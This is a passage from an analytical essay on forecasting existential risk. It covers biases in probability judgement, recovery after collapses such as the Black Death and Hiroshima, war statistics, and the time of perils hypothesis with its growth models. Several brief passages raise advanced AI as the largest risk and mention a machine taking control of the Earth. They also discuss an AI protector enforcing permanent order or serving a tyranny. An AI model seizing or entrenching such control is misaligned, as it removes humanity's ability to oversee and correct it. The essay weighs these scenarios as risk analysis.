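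They found the same effect in 245 students at the University of British Columbia. On average, some students put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people at 2.2%. Others put the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%.

No one in these experiments contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version of the question. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay, points out that people asked only about "suspension" also could not have taken it to mean suspension without an invasion, since their question didn't mention an invasion. People did contradict themselves in a 1980 study, in which Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 participants to rank possible results by likelihood if the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final. 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" above "Borg will lose the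 first set".

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that naming a cause makes a scenario a better story, and people judge better stories to be more likely. This could distort either half of the combined view. A detailed account of how an engineered virus escapes and spreads may seem more likely than "a catastrophic pandemic", and a detailed account of life in the year 3000 may seem more likely than "a good future". But Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to produce errors, and warned that the results don't show how common such errors are in ordinary judgement.

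People also give a possibility more weight when a question spells out what it includes, which psychologists call unpacking. *Support Theory* (1994) predicts that an event will seem more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen, and less likely when the description lists the alternatives. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found both effects when they described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Doctors given two diagnoses and "none of the above" assigned "none of the above" a probability of 50% on average. Doctors given three more diagnoses assigned those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, averaged 31% with the shorter list and 16% with the longer one.

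Another of their experiments is closer to a forecast about human survival. They told 52 expert physicians about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and asked each to estimate the probability of only one outcome. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but the averages add up to 164%. When the researchers divided the future into only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the average estimates from 149 medical students added up to 99%.

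*Medicine in words and numbers* later found totals above 100% for three other medical cases, whether people answered in words or numbers. One explanation, which *The Bayesian Sampler* develops, is that people judge a probability by bringing a few examples to mind and, because they have so few, keep their answers closer to 50% than the examples suggest. These errors cancel out when there are two outcomes, but with four, most of the true probabilities are below 50%, so most of the estimates are too high. Under the formula in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a person who drew ten examples and started with no preference between high and low answers would give four outcomes a total of about 117%. The physicians' total was far higher, so they may have drawn on very few examples, or the question may have made the outcome it named seem more important.

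A forecaster may therefore overstate the risk if she considers pandemics, nuclear war and AI separately and adds up her answers. But a list of dangers can also make the total seem smaller. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* reports that people thought an outcome less likely when they saw separate probabilities for the different ways it could happen than when they saw a single total. The effect was strong among people who didn't mention the total when they explained their answers, and absent among those who did. People also tend to underestimate how small risks build up through repeated exposure, according to research reviewed in *Narrative visualizations*, though the average may combine many people who severely underestimate the buildup with others who slightly overestimate it. Someone who underestimates how a 1% risk per century builds up would be too optimistic about the next ten thousand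 years.

Small changes to a question can prevent many of these errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of the students gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made this error, and when they also asked how many of the men were over 55, the share fell to 11%. A forecaster could similarly imagine 100 possible futures and sort them by whether an existential catastrophe happens before 2050, between 2050 and 2100, later, or never. If she then counted the good futures in the last group, she could not end up with 50 extinctions this century and 70 good futures.

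## Disasters from which civilisation recovers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so the surviving 1% could be the ancestors of nearly everyone who will ever live.

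Parfit's comparison of how bad the two wars would be depends on a forecast that the survivors would recover. *High risk, low reward* retells it with a recovery that takes centuries. If the survivors instead dwindled to nothing over three generations, the two wars would be almost equally bad. Anyone who expects a catastrophe but still expects a good long-run future must also forecast a recovery.

Bostrom contrasts existential risks with recoverable disasters, such as the world wars and the great plagues, which he calls endurable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, finds "obvious callousness" in this and warns that it comes close to rationalising the suffering of oppressed peoples. The word "endurable" does invite that reading, since these disasters were not endurable for the people they killed. But Bostrom classifies disasters by what remains possible afterwards,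 and a person can accept his classification while thinking that a war that kills a billion people would be the worst event in history.

### Why the long run can still look good

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to a catastrophe this century. She thinks the long run has an 80% chance of being good if the catastrophe happens, and a 95% chance if it doesn't. Her overall chance of a good long run is

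0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.32 + 0.57 = 0.89.

A forecaster can think a catastrophe 40% likely and still be 89% confident that the long run will be good. If she puts the chance of a good long run at 95% without a catastrophe and 80% with one, the 40% risk lowers her overall forecast by 6 points, from 95% to 89%.

Her 80% has to allow for the possibility that the catastrophe is existential. If one in ten of the catastrophes she has in mind would be, then the other nine must lead to a good long run about 89% of the time (80 ÷ 90). These figures stay within the limits on coherent forecasts, but only the facts about recovery can make them reasonable. They matter more the likelier the catastrophe is:

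| Chance of a good long run after a catastrophe | Overall, if a catastrophe is 40% likely | Overall, if a catastrophe is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 82% |
| 50% | 77% | 55% |
| 20% | 65% | 28% |

### Evidence from plagues and bombed cities

In the fourteenth century, the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and about a tenth of the world's people. According to a video script by A Happier World, a channel about doing good, Europe's population took two centuries to recover, but the plague did little harm to the continent's technological and economic development.

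After the Black Death, output per person rose in some places because the survivors had more land each. In *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015) estimate that output per person in England was about 40% higher in 1400 than just before the plague, although total output was much lower. Egypt did worse. In *The Black Death in Egypt and England* (2005), the historian Stuart Borsch argues that farming there declined for generations because landholders failed to maintain the irrigation system after so many of the peasants who worked on it had died. The effects of the plague therefore depended on what people had to maintain and who was responsible for maintaining it.

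Japanese cities recovered quickly from the Second World War. American bombers attacked 66 of them and destroyed almost half of their buildings. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) used the bombing to test whether a huge temporary shock changes a city's size permanently. It found that the cities that had lost most grew fastest afterwards. Within about 15 years, most had regained their former places in the ranking of Japanese cities by size.

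The atomic bomb killed around 140,000 people in Hiroshima, but the city had a limited rail service and working water pumps within days. A Happier World reports that its population regained its earlier level within a decade. Davis and Weinstein used a stricter test of whether a city had reached the size it would have been if its pre-war growth had continued. Nagasaki passed that test by about 1960 and Hiroshima by about 1975.

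The recoveries of Hiroshima and postwar Japan show that people can rebuild quickly when they still have knowledge, institutions and somewhere to bring supplies from. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and Japan had American aid and foreign trade. After a global catastrophe there might be no undamaged country to send help, so the speed of Japan's recovery is weak evidence of how long a global recovery would take.

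### From collapse to extinction

In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez assessed whether a collapse of civilisation, with no outside help, would lead to human extinction within about a generation. She defines collapse as almost all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power, water and government, failing at once for more than six months.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction |
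|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None of importance | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even before counting damage to infrastructure or the climate. Parfit's hypothetical war, which kills 99% of people, would leave about 80 million.

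Rodriguez expects the survivors to live at first on what is left in shops and warehouses. In the mildest case, these supplies would keep a shrinking population alive for one to ten years while people learned to farm, fish and hunt. She estimates that one to two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and that even if only a tenth of them could carry on, more than 50 million people would have the knowledge, skills and resources to survive.

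She also considers evidence against this. In the nineteenth century, the more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition were fit and well supplied, but they died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. Explorers in Australia and Florida died in much gentler country. Survivors of a collapse could make the same mistakes, but they would be scattered over every kind of terrain, and some would already know the land they lived on.

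Scattering makes extinction less likely because every group of survivors would have to die out. Rodriguez imagines that 99.9% of people die and that the 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance would be 45%, but she finds it hard to believe that a group that large would have a 99% chance of dying out.

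The weakness of this calculation is that it treats each group's survival as independent, which Rodriguez acknowledges makes extinction look less likely than it is. A drought in one valley doesn't affect people on another continent, but a global winter or a lingering engineered disease could kill many groups at once. If there is a 5% chance of something that would kill every group, the risk of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. She calls her work a first step, and few people have continued it. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that no university has a department for the subject and that governments have little reason to plan for a world in which almost everyone is dead.

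### From survival to recovery

Survivors who live by subsistence farming have avoided extinction but not recovered. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that such survivors probably would recover. As A Happier World summarises his chapter on collapse, a war that killed 99% of people would return the world's population to its level in 2500 BC. But the survivors would have far more to work with than people had then, including buildings, tools, libraries and machines to take apart and copy, and some would probably be engineers or chemists. The summary concludes that people would probably rebuild industry, though it could take centuries to return to today's level.

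*How long until recovery after collapse*, by Florian Jehn, divides recovery into three stages: from hunting and gathering to early farming or herding, then to a pre-industrial society, and then to industry. The time needed depends on how far back people start, and Jehn describes his figures for each stage as very rough. A slow recovery need not be dangerous in itself. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), uses the long survival of the genus *Homo* to argue that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 870,000. At that rate, even a 10,000-year recovery would carry only about a 1% risk of natural extinction.

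Fuel could be a greater obstacle than time. The first industrial societies burned coal that miners could reach with hand tools, and much of that coal is gone. A Happier World warns that 80 million people would find it extremely hard to industrialise without easily reached coal, and gives this as an extra reason to close coal power stations soon. Survivors could make charcoal from wood, as some Brazilian ironworks still do, build dams and water wheels, and melt down scrap steel instead of smelting ore. But charcoal needs land that people may also need for food. A lack of cheap energy could prevent industry from returning, not just delay it, because if output grew no faster than population, people would stay poor and have little to spare for machines.

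Depletion also limits how often people could recover. Suppose every industrial civilisation has a 60% chance of getting through its dangerous period and a 40% chance of collapsing, and that survivors rebuild after 90% of collapses. If they can keep trying indefinitely, the chance *p* that some civilisation eventually gets through satisfies *p* = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 × *p*, so *p* is about 94%. If there is only enough accessible fuel to rebuild once, *p* falls to about 82%.

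### Recovering the wrong things

People could regain all their technology after a collapse and still lose the good future they might have had. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" in the 2023 volume *How Worlds Collapse*, summarised it in a comment on A Happier World's script. He called both extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery unlikely, though impossible to rule out. He thought it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse for future progress than today's.

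Similarly, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, is interested in global catastrophes largely because a severe one might put civilisation on a worse long-term course. For example, warlords who controlled the remaining food might found the states that later rebuilt industry, and their successors might then have modern surveillance and no memory of elections. Coefficient Giving contrasts its concern with a view it associates with some people who care mainly about the very long-term future, that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction.

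The forecaster with the 89% may have overlooked this. Suppose she thinks people would regain industry after 95% of catastrophes, but that only 60% of the rebuilt civilisations would have a good long run. The chance of a good long run after a catastrophe is then 57%, not 80%, and her overall forecast drops to about 80%. It is hard to say whether 60% is too low. The survivors would inherit books about democracy and the abolition of slavery as well as books about steam engines, but a constitution, unlike an engine, doesn't work for everyone who follows the instructions.

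History offers only limited help with any of these estimates. *Learning from Collapse*, a slide deck from the School of International Futures (SOIF), reports that Ugo Bardi studied four major collapses in Europe over 2,500 years and found that rapid recovery followed each one, as depopulation freed resources for growth. The city of Rome, however, did not regain its peak ancient population until the 1930s. All these collapses were regional. No known disaster has killed more than a fifth of the world's people, so nobody has seen a global industrial society collapse or rebuild. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species* similarly concludes that extinction is deeply uncertain, because it would take events that are either unprecedented or historically very improbable.

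Rodriguez's argument makes survival after most imaginable catastrophes look likely. The case that survivors would regain industry is weaker, and the case that they would regain decent institutions is weaker still. Estimates of 50% and 80% for the chance of a good long run after a catastrophe are both defensible.

### Falling violence and rare, enormous wars

Some optimists doubt that a catastrophe is coming, because the world has been getting safer. Steven Pinker made the best-known case for this in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Homicide rates in western Europe have fallen at least tenfold since the Middle Ages. The great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War ended in 1953. Annual deaths in battle fell from almost 300 per 100,000 people during the Second World War to less than one in the early twenty-first century. Pinker credits stronger states, trade,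 the growing influence of women, wider sympathy and better reasoning. He later bet Martin Rees that no biological disaster above a certain scale would happen soon.

Trends in yearly deaths are poor evidence about the largest wars, because the sizes of wars follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which a single war can kill more people than all the others in a century put together. Human heights vary far less, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2018) found that among the larger wars between states, the chance that a war kills more than *x* people in battle is roughly proportional to *x*^(−0.53). The chance that a war exceeds a death toll ten times as high is therefore about 30% as great.

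A long quiet period is weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. The chance of getting through 80 years without one is 0.99^80, or about 45%. People could see violence fall throughout their lives while the annual risk of such a war stayed at 1%.

Cirillo and Taleb (2016) make this objection in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, which covers the past two thousand years. Extending the fat tail without limit would make the average death toll infinite, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than there are. They therefore transformed the figures to remove the limit set by the world's population, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. The resulting average was considerably larger than the average toll of recorded wars, because the record contains too few of the largest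 possible wars. They also found no trend in the gaps between very deadly conflicts.

Pinker had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Fooled by Belligerence* (2012). He pointed out that in his book he discusses the fat tail of wars at length, and claims that violence has declined without guaranteeing that the decline will continue. That is a fair defence of the book, but it undercuts some optimists' use of the book, because the past decline can be real without making a catastrophe in the next few decades unlikely.

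Clauset tested whether the peace since 1945 is unusual enough to count as a change. He modelled how deadly 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 were and how often they began, then simulated many histories in which the underlying risk of war never changes. Quiet periods like the one after 1945 and violent ones like the thirty years before it were not rare in these histories. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

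Large wars are so rare that Clauset's test could easily miss a real fall in the risk after 1945, and he says his result doesn't detract from the mechanisms others have proposed to explain the peace. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) examined the death tolls of all the wars in a similar set, instead of concentrating on the largest, and found evidence of a shift to less deadly wars, most likely around 1950. Both findings can be true, since ordinary wars may have become less deadly while the risk of an enormous one stayed about the same. A person who fears an enormous war can therefore accept most of Pinker's evidence.

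### Why survivors see too few disasters

Extinction would leave no one to record it, so people will find no past human extinctions in their history, whether the risk was tiny or they were very lucky.

Survivors' records may also contain too few near misses. Suppose that each of 1,000 inhabited planets has a 10% chance per century of a severe disaster, and that half of these disasters kill everyone on the planet. After a century, about 900 planets have had no disaster, 50 have survived one and 50 are dead. Historians on the 950 living planets would find that only about 5% had suffered a disaster, half the true rate. If nine in ten of the disasters killed everyone, they would find a rate of about 1%. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this effect an "anthropic shadow". If *p* is the chance of a disaster and *q* is the chance that it kills everyone, the rate among survivors is *p*(1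 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *pq*), so survivors' records most understate the deadliest kinds of disaster.

Long survival can still be evidence of safety, as it was for the civilisation that did not know its own hazard rate. But philosophers disagree about how far people can apply this reasoning to their own past, because they could not have observed their own extinction.

Humanity's long record of surviving natural dangers is reassuring. *Homo sapiens* has existed for 200,000 years, from which Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues calculate that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If the risk were that high, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. The researchers also considered whether survivorship bias could have distorted this limit, and thought it unlikely.

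The record of dangers that people have created is too short to show that humanity is likely to survive them. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. Even if they had carried a 0.8% risk of extinction every year, humanity would have had a better than even chance of surviving until now. Over a century, the same risk would add up to about 55%.

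## The claim that the danger is temporary

Anyone who thinks the yearly risk of extinction is now as high as 0.8%, but still expects people to be flourishing in the year 3000, must expect that risk to fall. The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that the risk will fall soon and stay low if humanity survives until then.

### Four premises

The philosopher David Thorstad, who wrote *High risk, low reward*, has criticised the hypothesis for several years. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he divides its most ambitious form into four premises:

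1. Existential risk is very high now, perhaps 10–20% this century.
2. It will fall quickly, within a few centuries.
3. It will fall very far, to perhaps a ten-thousandth or a hundred-thousandth of its present level per century.
4. It will then stay low, without exception, for a million years or even a billion.

Thorstad finds that the highest estimates of the value of preventing extinction rely on premises like these. The combined view requires less. If the risk fell from one in six per century to a twentieth of that and then stayed there, humanity would have an even chance of surviving about another 8,300 years. A reason for expecting the risk to fall can therefore be too weak to support Thorstad's four premises but strong enough to support optimism about the year 3000.

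### From Sagan to Ord

The mathematician John von Neumann raised this worry in 1955, before it had its current name, in an essay called "Can We Survive Technology?". *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the essay at length. Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. He recommended a long series of small, correct decisions rather than a cure.

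The astronomer Carl Sagan was more hopeful. In 1978 he called it premature to despair that all technical civilisations destroy themselves. In his book *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined the same story on many planets. Intelligent creatures discover the laws of nature and soon gain the power to alter their world. Some set limits on what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

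Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that we live during the "hinge of history". He thought that if people act wisely for the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period, and our descendants could then spread through the galaxy if necessary. But a period can be especially decisive without being especially dangerous. If people in a peaceful century wrote a constitution that governed the world permanently, that century would be a hinge of history but not a time of perils.

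In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord dates the start of the dangerous period to the first atomic test, in 1945. He estimates a one in six risk of existential catastrophe in the coming century, mostly from AI (one in ten) and engineered pandemics (one in thirty). He guesses that humanity has about a one in two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe over its whole future and fulfilling its potential. On these estimates, about a third of all the existential risk humanity will ever face falls within the coming century. He warns that each of his estimates for particular dangers could easily be three times too high or too low.

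Ord's two figures are consistent only if the danger declines. At a constant risk of one in six per century, the chance of survival would fall below one half within four centuries. If the risk instead fell by about a quarter every century, the chance of surviving for ever would be about one half. Ord expects a decline because he is optimistic about any civilisation that gets its act together, and he thinks ours may do so, perhaps this century.

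### Growing wiser

Sagan thought the danger came from humanity having "become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". If so, people will be safe once their wisdom catches up. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, and he thinks humanity could acquire them even if individual people stayed much the same. Bostrom suggested that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise over the century, as prejudice recedes and people get used to thinking about global risks.

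In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that nobody has explained why wisdom should grow so much, or how it would reduce the risk so sharply. He tries to work this out for two of Ord's virtues. A country with 5% of the world's people has reason to count only 5% of the possible victims of a global disaster. A united world would count all of them, but the danger would then matter at most twenty times as much to it, which is far less than premise 3 requires. To become more patient, governments can appoint commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

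The twentyfold figure measures how much more a united world would care, and the fall in risk depends on what the extra care could achieve. Governments that care only slightly more about a shared danger may sign a treaty that removes most of it, as they did in 1987 with the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. But industry soon had affordable substitutes for those chemicals, and nobody knows of a similar substitute for nuclear deterrence. Thorstad is right that an appeal to wisdom alone gives no reason to expect risk to fall by any particular amount.

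### Shulman's list of stabilising technologies

Carl Shulman, who has long studied existential risk, gives more specific reasons for thinking it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries, if civilisation survives that long. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from every natural disaster, and cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation to stop engineered diseases. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war would have the technology to survive the resulting nuclear winter, and local factories would let people rebuild without long supply chains. He also expects space colonies to make civilisation more robust, and safe AI systems to block dangerous ones.

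The last item on Shulman's list is stability. Advanced technology might let people make a policy permanent, for example by having AI police enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He expects the world to move from one arrangement to another until it reaches one that lasts. He puts the chance of this at over 50%, which is enough to give civilisation a very long life expectancy even if the risk in every other case stays high.

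His list is easier to assess than an appeal to wisdom because each item is a defence against a specific danger. On Ord's figures, however, some items matter far more than others. Protection from natural disasters would remove a risk of only about one in 10,000 per century, whereas engineered diseases and AI account for most of the one in six. In those two areas, the progress that helps defenders may also help attackers. Biologists who learn how to detect any pathogen will probably also learn much about how to design one. Even if every defence on the list worked, someone could still doubt premise 4, since people may keep inventing new weapons for as long as they invent defences.

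### Settling other planets

Sagan thought that every civilisation would have to travel into space to survive, and Elon Musk has given the same reason for wanting to settle Mars. Asteroids are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession, so settlements on other planets would protect civilisation much as backup copies protect data.

Thorstad replies that space settlements would protect people mainly from the smaller risks. Ord puts the risk from climate change at about one in 1,000 over the next century. Even if settlements removed that risk and all natural risks, they would lower Ord's estimate of the total risk only from about 16.7% to 16.6%. Engineered diseases can travel on spacecraft, and Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a machine that had taken control of the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

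Distance would offer more protection between stars than between planets. The astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that if nothing can travel faster than light, people in one star system might have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from another. Thorstad accepts this but thinks people will not settle many star systems for many millennia. Settlement could therefore help explain why risk would stay low in the very distant future, but it gives little reason to expect risk to fall in the next few centuries. Some writers also fear that settlement would add to the danger by giving people new reasons to fight.

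### Advanced AI as a protector

Many people who believe in the time of perils expect AI to end it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers a future in which a single power, perhaps an AI system, governs the world and can manage every existential risk. Such a power could watch for engineered diseases and stop wars before they began.

Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because he thinks it raises too many difficult questions about AI for one paper to settle. His criticisms of the hypothesis therefore do not address its most popular version. They do make that version more important, because if the other reasons to expect a rapid fall in risk are weak, the case for one depends mostly on AI.

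An optimist who relies on this argument must think that people will survive building the protector, even though AI is the largest risk on Ord's list. She must also expect someone decent to control it. Nielsen warns that even a completely obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if a dictator or a doomsday cult controlled it. Finally, she must hope that the lasting order is worth living in. Ord describes a "world in chains", which *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay, summarises as a global totalitarian regime that keeps absolute control through surveillance and indoctrination. Such a regime would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if the risk of extinction under it were close to zero.

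Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe when advanced AI arrives, a 60% chance of a protector that removes almost all later risk, and a 30% chance of a world that still faces a 5% risk per century. She should put the chance of surviving the next thousand years at about 78%, and the next ten thousand at about 60%. Nearly all of that 60% comes from the scenario with a protector. If she thinks one protector in ten would be a permanent tyranny, her chance of a good future in ten thousand years drops to about 54%.

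### Growing rich enough to buy safety

Pollution often rises while a country industrialises and then falls once the country is rich. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, argued that existential risk may follow the same curve.

His model economy produces two kinds of goods. People enjoy consumption goods, but these also create danger, while safety goods, such as systems for monitoring pandemics, reduce it. The hazard at any time is

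hazard = *δ* × *C*^*ε* × *H*^(−*β*).

Here *C* is the amount of consumption goods and *H* the amount of safety goods. The exponent *ε* measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, *β* measures how strongly safety goods lower it, and the constant *δ* sets its overall level. If *ε* is 1 and *β* is 0.8, doubling consumption doubles the hazard, and doubling safety goods cuts it by about 43%.

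For example, an economy with those exponents might produce 100 units, devote 1% of them to safety and face a hazard of 0.2% a year. Its output then grows tenfold.

| | Today | Ten times richer, 1% on safety | Ten times richer, 10% on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption goods (*C*) | 99 | 990 | 900 |
| Safety goods (*H*) | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Hazard per year | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.05% |
| Risk over a century at that hazard | 18% | 27% | 4% |

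Growth makes people less safe if they keep spending 1% on safety, but raising the share to 10% cuts the danger by more than three-quarters and still lets them consume nine times as much as before.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the second choice as a "pivot to safety". Richer people have two reasons to make it. Each extra purchase adds less to their lives, so they give up less when they spend money on safety instead. Their lives are also better, so they lose more if they die.

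Aschenbrenner wrote a later version of the model with the economist Philip Trammell. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses a standard formula in which a number *γ* sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more. It measures consumption so that life is only just worth living at a level of 1. If *γ* is 1.5, a year of life is worth 2 × (√*C* − 1) years of consumption to someone who consumes *C* units a year, with each unit valued at what a little more consumption is worth to that person. Someone who consumes 9 units a year would value a year of life at 4 years of consumption, and someone who consumes 36 would value it at 10.

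Under the best policy in the paper's model, humanity has some chance of surviving forever only if *γ* is greater than 1. If *γ* equals 1, the hazard eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is elapsed time, which is too slow for the total hazard over time to stay finite. If *γ* is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. Many economists estimate that *γ* is above 1, and the paper uses 1.5.

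### Objections to the growth model

Thorstad considers the growth argument one of the best for the time of perils. His first objection to the 2020 model is that it wrongly treats consumption as the source of the risk. The people who fear an existential catastrophe mostly fear engineered diseases and AI, which come from advances in technology, and people could make those advances without consuming more. Safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth, and Ord thinks developing such a system would be a bad idea.

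The later version addresses part of this objection by making technology the source of danger. The hazard is now *δ* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for it or by banning risky production methods. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how strongly the hazard responds to *A* and *x*. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 2, and technology advances tenfold while people keep their consumption constant, *x* and the hazard both fall to a tenth of their earlier values.

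That result depends on *β* being greater than *α*, so that people can always lower the hazard by putting all the gains from new technology into safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume this, and note that otherwise catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. An optimist who relies on the model therefore assumes that people can always buy enough protection against the dangers of new technology, which is a large part of what pessimists dispute.

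In the paper's illustrative simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today, rises until around 2049 and then declines. Humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe of its own making. Some of the numbers were chosen to make the curve easy to see, so the simulation isn't a forecast. Under its formula, the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year in the long run, so it halves about every 170 years and would take more than 2,000 years to fall ten-thousandfold. Even if everyone follows the best policy, the simulated danger declines much too slowly to satisfy premises 2 and 3, but the chance of a very long future is still better than even.

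Thorstad's other main objection is that real societies will not follow the best policy. Safety is a global public good, so every country benefits whoever pays for it, and each would rather let others pay. Politicians facing an election soon have little reason to spend on the distant future. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise warns that a lack of coordination could prevent the Kuznets curve from appearing. It also simulates a hazard that rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles, in which case growth makes people steadily less safe.

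Competition between companies causes a similar problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can either raise or lower the risk of doom. Wealth alone therefore doesn't guarantee that racing firms will shift resources to safety.

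People also disagree about what would happen if growth stopped. In the simplest version of the model, stagnation makes catastrophe certain, because people remain forever at a dangerous level of technology. A reader commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* expected instead that if growth halted for a thousand years, the hazard would drop almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangers.

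Whether faster growth lowers the total risk depends on whether the danger comes mainly from having a technology (state hazard) or from each new advance (step hazard). In a stagnant world, nuclear arsenals would remain dangerous, but nobody would build an untested superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, accept that if each new technology is like a single round of Russian roulette, speeding up changes only the date of each round, and stopping could save lives. But they conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises the total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

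### The case that the danger will rise

People who think existential risk is high today usually blame technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will be far more powerful than ours, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will keep rising.

Bostrom developed this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from a few ordinary materials. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known that this was impossible.

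Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crime or solve global problems together, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation if they could. His hypothesis is compatible with the claim that the danger is temporary, because people might leave that condition in time. But leaving it might require constant surveillance of everyone, and a government with that power could create the inescapable dystopia that Toby Ord calls a world in chains.

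The physicist Michael Nielsen is concerned about how many people will be able to do great harm. He argues that as science advances, small groups can do more good and more damage. He defines a recipe for ruin as a simple set of instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow cheaply to cause a catastrophe, though nobody knows of such a recipe today.

The number of people who can use a dangerous technology may matter more than how malicious they are. Suppose one person in ten million would use a recipe for ruin in any given year. If 10,000 people can follow it, the chance that somebody uses it that year is about 0.1%. If ten million people can, the chance is about 63%.

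Nielsen acknowledges that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on what people have already done. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to an immune one, and a missile is less dangerous if its targets have already built a shield. Inventing things in the right order could therefore prevent many disasters. He worries most about what he calls dominant recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what people had prepared. Self-replicating machines that consumed the living world might be one. Against a dominant recipe, people could spend almost everything on defence and still be in danger, so the assumption behind the growth model would fail.

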